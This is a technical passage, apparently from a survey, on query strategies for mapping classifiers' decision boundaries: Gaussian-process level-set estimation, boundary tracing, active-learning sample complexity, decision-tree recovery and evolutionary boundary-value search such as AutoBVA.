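The next query goes to the unsorted candidate with the greatest ambiguity, which is the distance from the threshold to the nearer end of its interval. For the candidate at 0.6, the ends are 0.14 below and 0.34 above the threshold, so its ambiguity is 0.14. That equals 3σ − |μ − t|, the straddle formula with a weight of 3 instead of 1.96. The only other difference from the straddle rule is the shrinking intervals.

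The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm sorts every candidate correctly for some threshold within ε of the real one. It also limits the number of queries. The tolerance ε applies to the score, and it can correspond to a wide range of inputs. If the acceptance score falls by 0.01 for each extra £1,000 of debt, an ε of 0.05 leaves the boundary uncertain by £5,000 in either direction.

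The theorem also assumes that the true function is a random draw from the very Gaussian process that the tester uses, and it needs a cautious weight. At query number n, with N candidates, the weight is

w = √(2 ln(Nπ²n² / 6δ)).

For 10,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, the multiplier on the surrogate's standard deviation starts at 5.0 and reaches 6.6 by the hundredth query. Gotovos and colleagues found their bound conservative and used a constant multiplier of 3 in their experiments, so the proof doesn't strictly cover the version they tested.

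Level-set estimation and the straddle rule performed about equally well on two sets of real measurements: the response times of 1,568 internet servers around the world, with a threshold of 200 milliseconds, and the chlorophyll concentration in a vertical slice of Lake Zurich. A rule that queried the input with the largest σ did clearly worse.

The straddle rule did much worse when it took the 30 highest-scoring candidates at once than when it chose one at a time, because the 30 tended to be close together. With the Gaussian process's settings fixed, σ depends on where the queries are but not on their answers, so the tester can pick one input, reduce σ around it without waiting for the answer, and then pick the next. Batches chosen this way were almost as accurate as single queries.

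The later *Truncated Variance Reduction* (Bogunovic, Scarlett and colleagues, 2016) picks the query that most reduces the total uncertainty above a cut-off across all the unsorted candidates. It can also account for queries that require more resources than others.

### Mapping where a model's error is too large

Lämmle and colleagues used a surrogate model to find a different kind of boundary, the one around the inputs on which a regression model's error stays within a tolerance. The error can be too large in either direction, so the tolerance has a positive and a negative threshold. The researchers fitted a Gaussian process to the error and queried the candidate that the process was most likely to put on the wrong side of a threshold. Each query requires the correct output as well as the model's, so the search needs a test oracle throughout.

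Lämmle and colleagues tested their method on artificial error functions with two to eight inputs. They scored each map by F1, which combines the share of "valid" predictions that are correct with the share of valid inputs found. Their method averaged 76.5% over the runs and finished at 92%. Random queries with a Gaussian process averaged 74.55%, about two points lower. The choice of surrogate mattered far more. Uncertainty sampling with boosted trees, a classifier that combines many small decision trees, averaged 39.35%. They suggest that the trees had too few samples to learn from.

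They then tested four kinds of trained model. On the hardest version of one benchmark, with eight inputs, 94.5% of the method's final "valid" verdicts were right, compared with 92.2% for random queries. But the method recognised only 92.1% of the valid inputs, compared with 96.8% for random queries. It is therefore the better choice when wrongly calling an input valid is dangerous, but the worse one when the aim is to use the model as widely as possible.

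### Gaussian processes for images

An image has far too many pixels for a Gaussian process to cover with a few thousand queries. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (Duan, Che and Yang, 2026) shrinks the search space by altering only the parts of the image that matter most to the prediction and by describing each change with a coarse grid of at most 4 × 4 cells, stretched smoothly over the pixels. Finding the important parts requires the network's gradients, so the full method is not black-box, although the Gaussian process uses only class scores.

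The search tries to raise a weighted combination of two scores. If T is the score of a chosen target class and O that of the original class, the objective is

λT − (1 − λ)O, with λ = T/(T + O).

Duan and colleagues describe λ as a weight that shifts attention from one class to the other during the search, but the expression simplifies to (T² − O²)/(T + O), which equals T − O and is zero where the two classes have equal scores. The search picks changes with a high μ + σ, so it moves toward the border and continues past it into the target class. This makes it good at finding changed predictions, but it doesn't concentrate queries along the border as the straddle rule would.

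The experiments used six image classifiers, 100 starting images per dataset and 10,000 altered images for each. For VGG16, a network that classifies small photos, the full method found 4,752.0 altered images with a changed prediction. Without the restriction to important regions, the method needs no gradients and found 2,580.6. With random choices in place of the Gaussian process, it found 237.6.

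There is reason to be cautious about the remarkable twentyfold advantage reported over random search. On all six networks, the count for random search is 5.0% of the count for the full method, to the last printed digit. Separate measurements on such different networks would normally vary more.

### When the surrogate is confidently wrong

Every rule so far relies on the surrogate's own estimate of where it might be wrong. If the surrogate misclassifies a region with little uncertainty, the region scores low, no query goes there, and the mistake remains. For example, if the first queries miss a small pocket of refusals inside the accepted region, the surrogate predicts "accept" throughout the area, and uncertainty sampling may never query the pocket, however large the budget is.

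A Gaussian process offers some protection, since σ is large wherever data are lacking. But it judges "lacking" by its length scale. Suppose the tester has made one query, at a debt of £10,000, and got an acceptance score of 0.9. The general average is 0.5, the threshold is also 0.5, and the maximum σ is 0.5. With a standard type of Gaussian process, a candidate at £20,000 gets these values:

| Length scale | μ | σ | Straddle score |
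|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| £50,000 | 0.89 | 0.10 | −0.20 |

The candidate is well worth querying with the shorter length scale, but with the longer one, the surrogate's prediction is almost certain on the basis of a single observation £10,000 away. If the model actually refuses at £20,000, the tester is unlikely to find out soon. Testers usually estimate the length scale from the query results, so a few early results that happen to look smooth can make the estimate too long.

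Gotovos and colleagues saw a search get stuck in an experiment where the threshold was a percentage of the highest chlorophyll level in the lake, and the algorithm had to estimate that maximum during the search. A version of the straddle rule settled on a wrong estimate and never corrected it. Their own algorithm for this task always queried the most uncertain remaining point and reached high accuracy, though it needed notably more samples than when the threshold was known.

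### Making the search explore

One remedy is to spread the queries along the surrogate's border. Betti and colleagues generate candidates by simulating a ball that rolls along a valley whose floor is the current border. Momentum keeps the ball moving along the valley, and the walls keep it near the floor. They then pick a batch of the positions it visited that are far from each other and from earlier queries.

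They compared the rolling-ball method with plain uncertainty sampling and random queries on three borders in a square, each wavier than the last, and repeated each search from 200 different starts. Besides F1, they measured the Hausdorff distance, the largest gap between the true border and the estimated one. An estimate that misses one short stretch of the border can have a high F1 and still a large Hausdorff distance. On the least wavy border, every method reached a high F1. On the other two, uncertainty sampling had a larger Hausdorff distance than random queries because it missed whole stretches. The rolling-ball method had the smallest Hausdorff distance overall. But on the waviest border, random queries did best in the early rounds, which suggests starting with a larger initial set when the border may be complicated.

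All three borders were single unbroken curves. Spreading queries along the estimated border doesn't help find a separate pocket, because the estimate has no border there.

Changing the weight on σ moves some queries farther from the estimated boundary. Lämmle and colleagues did something similar by scoring a candidate well only if the surrogate might be wrong by more than a set margin. This favours inputs with uncertain predictions over those right beside the boundary, and it improved F1 slightly. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms* (2024) replaces 1.96 with a weight drawn at random for each query, the square root of a chi-squared variable with two degrees of freedom. The weight averages 1.25, exceeds 1.96 about 15% of the time, and is occasionally much larger. Unlike the weight in the 2013 theorem, it doesn't have to grow with the number of queries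 or candidates.

No reasonable weight can make up for a σ that is far too small. In the example with a length scale of £50,000, the candidate's score becomes positive only if the weight exceeds 3.96, which happens about once in 2,500 draws. Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) address this case more directly by choosing queries expected to enlarge the region known to be above the threshold and adding a term for variance. They prove that the search keeps exploring in the long run even if the assumptions behind the Gaussian process are wrong. The proof concerns the limit of many queries, so it gives little assurance for a search limited to a few hundred.

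The most dependable protection is to choose some inputs without the surrogate. If a tester uses 100 of 500 queries on uniformly random inputs, the chance of hitting a pocket that fills 3% of the input space is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%, whatever the surrogate predicts. For a pocket that fills 0.1%, the chance is only about 10%. Evolutionary searches, which keep many different solutions at once, are another way to avoid concentrating on one stretch of the boundary.

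### Following the border without a surrogate

With only two features, a tester can trace the boundary without a surrogate. In *Epsilon-Neighborhood Decision-Boundary Governed Estimation (EDGE) of 2D black box Classifier Functions*, Goutham, DalferroNucci and colleagues (2025) start with one input from each class and repeatedly halve the gap between them until it is less than ε. They then draw a circle of radius ε around each point. The circles cross at two places, one on either side of the pair, and the tester queries the one that lies ahead. This new point and the earlier point of the opposite class form the next pair. Repeating these steps produces a strip of small triangles along the boundary, until the trace returns to its start. If the trace reaches the edge of the input space, it follows the edge until the class changes again.

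Each point on the walk belongs to a boundary pair, so the border passes within ε of it. Uncertainty sampling gives no such assurance. Goutham and colleagues compared EDGE with a full grid and with a support vector machine that had the same number of queries as EDGE. The errors below are average distances between the true border and the points or border found, summed over both sides, for ε = 0.05:

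| Test function | Queries, EDGE and SVM | Queries, grid | Error, EDGE | Error, SVM | Error, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbrock | 1,948 | 58,081 | 0.052 | 0.600 | 0.051 |
| Goldstein–Price | 2,262 | 94,221 | 0.052 | 0.530 | 0.051 |
| Beale | 1,903 | 67,721 | 0.055 | 0.374 | 0.054 |

EDGE was as accurate as the grid while using about 30 to 40 times fewer queries. Halving ε roughly doubles the length of the walk but quadruples the number of grid points. The comparison with the support vector machine is less conclusive, because Goutham and colleagues used the default settings for its kernel, which controls how sharply its border can bend, whereas Betti and colleagues retuned theirs after every batch.

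EDGE also has little overhead. On the Rosenbrock function it took 0.13 seconds, while the other search took 23 minutes because it had to refit its support vector machine. This difference hardly matters when each query is a simulation that runs for minutes, and a surrogate that saves queries is then worth the extra computation. But many trained classifiers return a label in milliseconds, so the surrogate can take longer than the queries it saves.

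The assurance covers only the points on the walk, not the whole border. The walk can miss a spike narrower than ε between two steps, and it never reaches a separate pocket because it traces the outline of a single region. The walk also depends on having only one way forward. With three features the border is a surface, which a single walk can't cover, and Goutham and colleagues leave higher dimensions to future work.

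## How boundary finding relates to active learning

Uncertainty sampling and query by committee come from active learning, where the aim is to train a classifier with as few labelled examples as possible. An active learner and a boundary tester both choose an input, get its class and use the result to choose the next input. The main difference is that a boundary tester only has to run the model to get the class, while an active learner may rely on a person. In an example from Castro and Nowak's *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, an expert reads each document and decides whether it is about finance or sports, which takes time, and the expert may be wrong.

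A model's output is always the correct label for mapping that model's decision boundary. If a credit model refuses an applicant by mistake, the correct label is still "refuse". Most classifiers also give the same output every time for the same input, so the labels contain no noise. As Jiménez and Pujol point out, a flexible enough copy can therefore fit all of them perfectly. In ordinary training, a perfect fit is often a sign that the classifier has memorised errors in the labels, but here any misfit is an error in the copy.

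The two tasks also have different aims. Active learning aims to predict the true labels, so it can ignore stretches of the boundary where no data occur. A tester is looking for the model's own boundary, including the kinks that make the model less accurate. Copying a classifier has nearly the same aim as testing. *Copying Machine Learning Classifiers* (2019) defines it as replicating the classifier's decision boundary as exactly as possible, without its training data. *Sampling Unknown Decision Functions to Build Classifier Copies* (2019) does this with synthetic inputs, which the model labels. The person making the copy has to choose how to distribute these inputs. A copy that agrees with a credit model on 99% of uniformly random applicants may agree much less often on the bank's real applicants if many of them are near the boundary.

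Freund, Seung and colleagues cite a proof by Eisenberg and Rivest that queries a learner constructs itself can't reduce the number of examples needed for PAC learning, the standard theory in which a learner must be accurate on inputs from an unknown distribution. Wang and Dughmi note in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (2026) that without samples from this distribution, all the real inputs could lie where the learner never queried. Theorists therefore usually count only the labels, not the unlabelled samples.

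### People could not label constructed digits

Active learning researchers tried constructing inputs early on, an approach called query learning. Baum and Lang tested it on artificial problems in which a neural network with random weights supplied the labels. Ordinary training reached 97% accuracy on a small problem in less than a day. On larger problems, it was stuck after 150 hours, classifying only 90% of the training data correctly. Query learning worked on these problems because the target network could label any input the algorithm constructed.

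Using queries to search for a boundary failed when people had to supply the labels. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes how Lang and Baum applied a query algorithm to handwritten digits in 1992. The algorithm typically asked about a "random-looking blur" midway between a 5 and a 7, and people's answers were very inconsistent. Any search that closes in on a boundary produces inputs that are hard to tell apart. The paper adds that, according to studies in cognitive psychology, people are generally inconsistent about exactly where a concept ends.

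Sometimes a constructed input has no correct label. Balcan, Blais and colleagues give the example of medical diagnosis in *Active Property Testing*. Researchers can test an existing patient for diabetes, but they can't find out whether the same patient would have it at a different age or with a different family history. Many programs also represent a document as a list of word counts, and a list with altered counts isn't a text that anyone could read and label.

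A tester can still find a boundary using inputs that are meaningless to a person, because the classifier labels them anyway. A digit classifier outputs a class for any grid of pixels, just as a document classifier does for any list of word counts. Repeatedly halving the interval between an image of a 5 and an image of a 7 therefore works even if a person can't recognize any of the images in between.

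The same objection applies when a person has to judge the result. Suppose the search ends with two nearly identical blurs, one classified as a 5 and the other as a 7. They are a valid boundary pair, but nobody can say which output is wrong, if either is. Angluin and colleagues suggest letting people answer "I don't know" and accepting either class for those inputs. A tester could do the same and count a failure only where people agree on a class and the model outputs a different one.

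### Choosing from a pool or constructing inputs

Because of these problems, most active learners choose from a pool of existing unlabelled inputs. This restriction can require many queries even when the border is a straight line. Wang and Dughmi explain why with points on a curve. Suppose the pool consists of 1,000 points spaced around a circle, and the border is a line that cuts off exactly one of them. Any of the 1,000 could be the one cut off, and querying a point on the larger side rules out only that point, so finding the right one takes about 1,000 queries in the worst case.

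A tester who can construct inputs would query points far outside the circle. The line divides the whole plane, so nearly half of all distant points lie beyond it. Each query there rules out about half of the remaining directions, so about ten are enough to find the right one. In general, if the learner may misclassify a share ε of inputs, finding a straight border in two dimensions takes on the order of 1/ε labels from a pool but only log(1/ε) constructed queries.

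A large and varied pool can sometimes make up for this. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, studied straight borders through a known point, where only an input's direction from that point matters. Instead of constructing an input, the learner can query a pool input in almost the same direction, or one in almost the opposite direction and reverse its class. Sharma proves that this takes nearly as few labels as constructed queries under two conditions. Inputs must occur in or opposite every range of directions, and no flat surface through the known point may contain a positive share of them. With n features and a probability δ of failure, the number of labels is on the order of

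n · log³n · log(n/(εδ)).

The drawback is that the pool must be large. For Sharma's method, its size grows exponentially with the number of features, even when all directions are equally common. If the pool size is fixed in advance and there are at least three features, some distributions that meet both conditions still require on the order of 1/ε labels.

Straight borders in arbitrary positions are harder. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) proves that if the smaller class makes up a share p of the inputs, a learner with d features and a pool of m inputs may need about d/(p log m) labels, leaving out smaller factors. Because m appears only in a logarithm, increasing the pool from a million inputs to a trillion just halves this number. A bank has the same problem if it tests its credit model only on past applicants' records, even though it could also run the model on constructed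 records.

Constructing inputs doesn't help with every border. In another of Wang and Dughmi's examples, one class occupies only a short interval on a line. If the interval could be in any of 1,000 places, each query that misses it rules out one place, so the search may need about 1,000 queries with or without constructed inputs. This is the simplest version of the problem of small pockets, and no rule for choosing hard-label queries can avoid it in the worst case.

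In 2015, Hanneke and Yang found exactly which kinds of classifier a learner can always learn with about log(1/ε) labels when it picks its queries from a pool. Their criterion is the star number, the largest number of inputs for which some classifier of that kind can be adjusted to change its output on any one input without changing it on the others. A learner can always succeed with that few labels only if the star number is finite. It is infinite for straight lines in the plane, because however many points lie on a circle, a line can separate any one of them from the rest. Wang and Dughmi conjecture a similar criterion for constructed queries.

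### How many queries a border takes

The simplest boundary is a threshold between 0 and 1. Ten queries, each halving the interval that contains the threshold, narrow it to a width of 1/1,024, or slightly less than 0.001. With random queries, it takes about 1,000 for the nearest query on each side to be, on average, within 0.001 of the threshold.

With d features, the border is a surface of d − 1 dimensions. Suppose every feature runs from 0 to 1 and the border gives one feature as a function of the others, as when a bank sets the highest permitted debt for each income. If the border isn't too steep, the tester can lay out parallel lines a distance ε apart and halve along each one. This takes about (1/ε)^(d−1) lines. For ε = 0.01, with seven halving queries per line, the numbers are:

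| Features | Lines | Queries with halving | Points in a full grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 700 | 10,000 |
| 11 | 10²⁰ | 7 × 10²⁰ | 10²² |

Repeatedly halving each line takes seven queries instead of a hundred, but the number of lines still grows a hundredfold with every added feature. With 11 features, as in Zhu and Bayley's wine-quality models, even one query per line would take about three million years at a million queries per second. The EDGE method follows the same formula with two features, so halving ε only doubled the length of its walk.

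Choosing queries better can't avoid this growth in the number of queries if the border may be any surface of limited slope. To avoid it, the tester has to assume more about the border's shape or map less of it. If the border is assumed to be straight, finding it in 11 dimensions takes on the order of 11 × log₂(100), or about 73, constructed queries. Searches such as HopSkipJump map less of the border, looking only for the point on it nearest to one input.

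### Smoothness and noise

Castro and Nowak worked out how the number of labels depends on how smooth and how noisy a border is. They measured excess error, which is how much more often a classifier is wrong than the best possible one. Their rates are minimax rates, meaning the best that any method can guarantee on the hardest problem of a given kind. With n labels, the excess error falls roughly in proportion to

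n^(−κ/(2κ + ρ − 2)) for active learning, and
n^(−κ/(2κ + ρ − 1)) for passive learning,

where a passive learner chooses its inputs without looking at any labels. The symbols mean the following:

- ρ = (d − 1)/α measures the complexity of the border, where d is the number of features.
- α is the border's smoothness. With α = 1 its slope is limited, and with α = 2 the slope also changes gradually.
- κ describes the noise. With κ = 1, the probability of a label jumps at the border, which includes the case without noise. With κ = 2, it passes steadily through one half, and with larger values it is even flatter there.

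For d = 11, α = 1 and κ = 1, the active exponent is −1/10 and the passive one is −1/11. Reaching an excess error of 0.01 then takes about 10²⁰ labels with active learning or 10²² with passive learning, ignoring constant factors. These numbers are the same as for the lines and the full grid. A smoother border with α = 2 reduces the label counts to 10¹⁰ and 10¹².

Label noise near the decision boundary reduces the advantage of active learning over passive learning. The parameter κ describes this noise, and a larger κ means that labels near the boundary are closer to coin flips. With one feature and κ = 1, the excess error can fall exponentially with the number of active queries. With one feature and κ = 2, reaching an excess error of 0.001 takes about 1,000 active labels or 32,000 passive ones. As κ grows further, the error falls at almost the same rate for active and passive learning, because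 labels near the boundary do little to guide the search.

Plain halving is risky with any noise, since one wrong answer discards the half that contains the threshold. Castro and Nowak describe a safer version that keeps a probability for every possible position of the threshold. Suppose each answer is right 90% of the time and the first query, at 0.5, indicates that the threshold is to the left. The left half then gets 90% of the probability, and the next query goes to 0.278, the new median. For a variant that places its queries on a grid, 91 queries guarantee an average error of at most 0.001, compared with about ten when there is no noise.

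A tester faces noise when a classifier randomises its input, as in the defence that Chen and colleagues tested. Castro and Nowak expect noise in the features to produce a κ of 2. For d = 11 and α = 1, going from κ = 1 to κ = 2 raises the number of queries a tester needs to locate the border within 0.01 from about 10²⁰ to 10²⁴. But it lowers the number a learner needs for an excess error of 0.01 from 10²⁰ to 10¹², because near a noisy border even the best classifier is wrong almost half the time, so misclassifying those inputs adds little excess error.

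### What "adaptive" means in the theory

In everyday language, a search is adaptive if each query depends on earlier results, so every steered method is adaptive. In later theory, a method is adaptive if it reaches the best possible rate without being given the border's smoothness (α) or the noise level (κ). Castro and Nowak call sequential choice "active sampling" rather than "adaptive". Their own method isn't adaptive in the theoretical sense, because it needs α and κ to set the spacing of its lines.

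Locatelli, Carpentier and Kpotufe (2017), in *An Adaptive Strategy for Active Learning with Smooth Decision Boundary*, gave the first adaptive method that reaches the best rates, up to logarithmic factors, with several features. To cope with an unknown noise level, the method repeatedly queries the midpoint and the two quarter points of the remaining interval on each line. The midpoint may lie on the border, where the answers are useless, so the search moves on once the labels of either the midpoint or both quarter points are known with enough confidence. In each case the interval shrinks by half. The method repeats the whole procedure on finer and finer grids of lines until the queries run out.

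The method does not know the border's smoothness, α, so it tries increasing guesses. Low guesses are safe, because a border that is smooth to degree 2 is also smooth to degree 1, but they leave a wide strip around the border unclassified. Higher guesses narrow the strip. A guess above the true α can lead to wrong classifications, but the method never overwrites earlier classifications, so the mistakes stay within the strip left unclassified by the guesses that were not too high.

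The method still requires a known constant that limits how much the border can vary. It also assumes, as Castro and Nowak's method does, that each line crosses the border at most once. A pocket of refusals inside the accepted region breaks this assumption, so the guarantee doesn't cover that case.

### Counting the pieces and holes of a border

In another branch of active learning, the goal is to recover the border's topology, including how many separate pieces, loops and holes it has. A credit model with a single debt limit for each income has a border in one piece. If the model also has a pocket of refusals inside the approved region, the border has a second piece, a closed loop around that pocket.

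In *Finding the Homology of Decision Boundaries with Active Learning*, Li, Dasarathy and colleagues connect each input in an unlabelled pool to its neighbours to form a graph. They query random points until they find two of different classes. Then they find the shortest path between points of different classes, query the point halfway along it and repeat this until they find two neighbours with different classes. This is halving on a graph, and it queries only inputs already in the pool. From the points near the boundary, they build a network of triangles and similar shapes and count its pieces and holes at several scales.

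The random queries have to find every separate region. According to Li and colleagues' bound, if the smallest connected group of same-class points makes up 3% of the pool, finding every region with 95% confidence takes about 240 random queries. If the smallest group makes up 0.1%, it takes about 10,600. The path searches then take at most ⌈log₂N⌉ + 1 queries for each point near the border, where N is the size of the pool. For a pool of 10,000 points, that is at most 15 queries each, so the bound guarantees fewer queries than querying every point only if fewer than about one point in 15 is near the border.

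The pool must also be dense enough. For a noise-free classifier whose border is a circle of radius 1, every point on the circle must have a pool point of each class within a distance of about 0.086. The guarantee requires a smooth border, so it excludes borders with square corners, such as those a decision tree can produce.

Li and colleagues used the method to help choose a model for a dataset, so their labels described the data. If the labels come from a trained model instead, the same procedure counts the pieces and holes of that model's decision boundary.

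### Checking a property without learning the border

Sometimes a tester only wants to know whether a decision boundary has a certain property, such as being straight. Theoretical computer scientists call this property testing. With a probability of at least two thirds in each case, a property tester must accept a classifier that has the property and reject one that differs from every such classifier on at least a share ε of inputs. Balcan and colleagues studied active property testing, where the tester may query only inputs from an unlabelled sample.

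One property that Balcan and colleagues test is whether a class occupies at most k separate intervals of a single feature. Their test repeatedly draws a random input and a second one very close to it, and measures how often the two are a boundary pair, meaning that the model gives them different classes. Since k intervals have at most 2k ends, and a pair within a distance s straddles any given end with a probability of at most s/2 when inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, at most a share ks of the pairs can differ. Conversely, Balcan and colleagues prove that if s is small enough and few pairs differ, the class is close to a union of k intervals.

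The number of queries the test needs grows in proportion to 1/ε⁴ but doesn't depend on k, whereas learning the intervals takes a number proportional to k. For ε = 0.1, the test has to detect whether pairs differ more often than about once in 3,200, which takes hundreds of thousands of pairs. For a credit model with two or three intervals, finding the intervals themselves takes far fewer queries.

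The saving is more useful for straight borders with many features. Balcan and colleagues show that, for normally distributed inputs with n features, checking whether a border is straight takes on the order of √n labels, while learning where it runs takes on the order of n. With 10,000 features, checking takes about 100 times fewer labels, again ignoring constants. A tester who can construct inputs needs only a fixed number of queries for the statistic behind the test, however many features there are.

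### Recovering a whole decision tree

A tester who knows what kind of model produces the boundary can try to recover the model exactly. Huang and Jin (2025), in *Approximate Optimal Active Learning of Decision Trees*, did this for decision trees with only yes-or-no features. They assume the tester knows the number of features and the depth of the tree. Their program represents all possible trees as one logical formula and estimates how many remain consistent with the answers so far. It then queries the input on which the remaining trees are most evenly divided.

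With three yes-or-no features and a depth of two, there are 3³ × 2⁴ = 432 possible decision trees, because each of the three nodes tests one of three features and each of the four leaves has one of two classes. In Huang and Jin's worked example, seven queries identified the tree, reducing the estimated number of possible trees from 432 to 216, 108, 72, 35, 17, 9 and finally 1. Three such features allow only eight different inputs, so the method needed just one query fewer than testing every input.

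The savings varied in larger experiments. With five features, the program needed 9 of the 32 possible inputs for a tree of depth two, but 26 for one of depth four. The depth-four search started with 2 × 10¹⁵ possible trees, and choosing one query took up to about 4,000 seconds. An estimated 41 million trees were still consistent with the answers when it ended, but a separate check showed that no two of them differed in output on any input. The method therefore recovers the tree's behaviour, though not always its structure. One wrong answer could rule out the true tree, so the method suits deterministic models better than human labellers.

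Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees*, study how the number of labels needed grows with the size of the dataset. They prove that a power of the logarithm of the dataset's size is enough if no path through the tree tests the same feature twice and the data form a regular grid. If either condition fails, the number can grow as a power of the size itself. Wang and Dughmi's example helps explain the first condition, since a path that tests debt twice can cut out a short interval. Their algorithm also works when no tree fits the labels perfectly, with an error at most 1 + ε times that of the best tree.

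### Test sets from which the program can be learned

The link between learning and testing predates most of these methods. *Beyond Pass/Fail* (Rahman and Eisty, 2025) traces it to work by Budd and Angluin in 1982 and by Weyuker in 1983. Weyuker criticised calling a test set adequate once it has run every statement or branch of a program, because the program can pass and still contain errors. The alternative was to call a test set adequate if someone could infer the program's behaviour from the tests alone. Weyuker built a trial system that inferred small LISP programs from examples of their inputs and outputs.

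Whether a test set is adequate in this sense depends on which programs are possible. In the credit example, "accept" at £5,000 of debt and "refuse" at £20,000 are consistent with any limit in between, so these two tests are inadequate. The tester can keep halving the interval until it is less than £15 wide. If the model has only one limit at this income, all the models that still fit then agree outside that interval, but if the output may change three times, many models that disagree there still fit, and the tests remain inadequate.

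Testers later turned this idea into a procedure called learning-based testing, which follows the same loop as a search with a surrogate model. Walkinshaw and Fraser's committee of formulas is one example. Testers use the procedure to choose each new test, and they stop when the inferred model matches the program.

No general method can prove that two programs always give the same output, so testers settle for an approximate match. Rahman and Eisty credit Romanik with bringing the PAC framework into testing for this purpose in 1997. For a boundary map, a tester can compare the surrogate with the real classifier on 300 fresh random inputs. If the two disagreed on at least 1% of all inputs, they would agree on all 300 less than 5% of the time. But disagreement on 1% of inputs can mean a large error in the boundary. If debts in the test range from £0 to £50,000 and the inputs are spread evenly,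 a surrogate whose debt limit is off by £500 on average would disagree with the classifier on only 1% of them.

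## Searching for many different boundary pairs

Halving turns two inputs of different classes into one boundary pair, and a tester can repeat it from new starting inputs as often as the budget allows. But the new pairs may be close to earlier ones. If most of a bank's sample applicants earn around £40,000, most of the pairs will show the debt limit at about that income, and the tester will learn little about the limit at £90,000. Evolutionary search can collect pairs from many parts of the boundary.

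### Population, mutation, fitness and selection

An evolutionary search improves a set of candidate solutions, called the population, in rounds called generations. In each generation, the program copies some candidates and makes small random changes to the copies (mutation). It then scores every candidate with a fitness function and keeps the best for the next generation (selection). The program can compute the score from the model's outputs, so the search doesn't need gradients.

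A tester can search for a border by making each candidate a pair of inputs. Suppose the fitness is zero if both inputs have the same class and otherwise grows as the inputs get closer. In one pair in the population, both applicants have an income of £40,000, and the model accepts the one with debts of £5,000 and refuses the one with debts of £20,000. In another pair, both have an income of £90,000, and the model accepts the one with debts of £10,000 and refuses the one with debts of £60,000. If the search copies the first pair and a mutation raises the £5,000 to £9,000, the classes still differ and the gap shrinks to £11,000, so the copy replaces its parent. If the mutation raises it to £14,000 instead, the model refuses both applicants and the search drops the copy.

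The pair at £40,000 started with the smaller gap, so it has the higher fitness. Its copies can fill the whole population within a few generations, leaving no pair at £90,000. Average fitness still improves, because the average gap has shrunk.

To find many different pairs, searches usually keep a separate archive of the boundary pairs found so far. The search adds a new pair if it differs enough from the stored ones, or if its two inputs are closer together than those of the stored pair it most resembles. Some searches also include a pair's distance from the archive in its fitness, so that a pair on an unexplored stretch of the boundary scores well even if its inputs are still fairly far apart.

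### The program derivative

In 2019, Feldt and Dobslaw proposed a score for pairs called the program derivative. Like a derivative in calculus, it compares a change in output with the change in input that caused it. For two inputs a and b to a program P,

PD(a, b) = d_out(P(a), P(b)) / d_in(a, b),

where d_in is the distance between the inputs and d_out the distance between the outputs. *Automated black-box boundary value detection* illustrates this with a function called bytecount, which converts a number of bytes into readable text. Here the output distance is the difference in length between the two texts:

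| Inputs | Outputs | Output distance | Input distance | Program derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99,949 and 99,951 | 99.9 kB and 100.0 kB | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 99,949 and 99,950 | 99.9 kB and 100.0 kB | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 999,949,999 and 999,950,000 | 999.9 MB and 1.0 GB | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The pairs that start at 99,949 cross the same boundary, and the pair whose inputs are closer together has the higher derivative. The pair near a billion has an even higher derivative because its outputs differ more.

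Hard labels have no such degrees of difference, so the output distance is 1 for any two different classes and 0 otherwise. In the credit model, where the limit is £12,050, an accepted debt of £12,000 and a refused one of £12,100 give a derivative of 1/100, or 0.01. Debts of £12,040 and £12,060 give 1/20, or 0.05. For boundary pairs, the derivative therefore depends only on the distance between their inputs. Two equally tight pairs get the same score whether they are next to each other or at opposite ends of the border, so the score can't guide the search towards parts of the border still missing from the map.

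It is also zero for every pair of inputs from the same class, so it cannot guide the search inside a region. The search has to start from inputs of different classes or find a change of class by trial and error.

### AutoBVA

The same paper introduces AutoBVA, a tool that uses the program derivative to find boundaries in ordinary programs with whole-number inputs. It proposes pairs, selects the promising ones and groups them into clusters for the tester.

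The search for pairs begins with a random input. Only about one in ten trillion random 64-bit integers lies between minus a million and a million, so AutoBVA replaces a random number of the leading binary digits with zeros. This brings about a third of the starting values below a million.

From there, the tool can use either of two local searches. Local neighbour sampling changes each input by 1 in both directions and compares the outputs. Boundary crossing search picks one input and one direction and takes longer and longer steps until the output changes. For example, starting from 13 February 2022 and lowering the day, it tries 12, 10, 6 and −2. Day −2 produces an error, so the search narrows the interval between 6 and −2 until it reaches days 0 and 1.

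In the experiments, AutoBVA selected every pair whose outputs differed in length. Comparing lengths is fast but crude. It caught a change in an error message from position 9 to position 10, but would miss one from position 7 to position 8. It also ranks named classes arbitrarily. In a program that classifies people by body mass index, "Obese" and "Severely obese" differ by nine characters, while "Normal" and "Overweight" differ by four. At the same input distance, the derivative is therefore more than twice as high for the first border, a difference with no medical basis.

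A tester can't read hundreds of thousands of pairs, so AutoBVA groups them. It first sorts them by whether both outputs are valid, one is valid and the other is an error, or both are errors. Within each group, it clusters the pairs by how much their two outputs differ from each other and from the outputs of other pairs. The tester then sees one short example from each cluster. For the body mass index program, this reduced about 374,000 pairs to 15 clusters.

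Five of those clusters showed jumps between classes that aren't neighbours. For instance, the program classifies a person 1 cm tall as "Underweight" at 0 kg and "Severely obese" at 1 kg, which shows that it has no sensible lower limit on height. In a date function from the programming language Julia, a year of about 758 trillion produced supposedly valid dates that bore no resemblance to the input. Across 613 functions in Julia's core library, 30-second runs found boundary pairs in about seven out of ten, and one pair exposed a mismatch between the language's behaviour and its documentation.

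The results for the date function also show why the number of pairs is a poor measure of success. In ten minutes, local neighbour sampling found an average of 4,352 pairs and boundary crossing search found 897. But the pairs from local neighbour sampling covered 5 of the 11 known clusters, while those from boundary crossing search covered 7.5 on average.

### One pair for each kind of change

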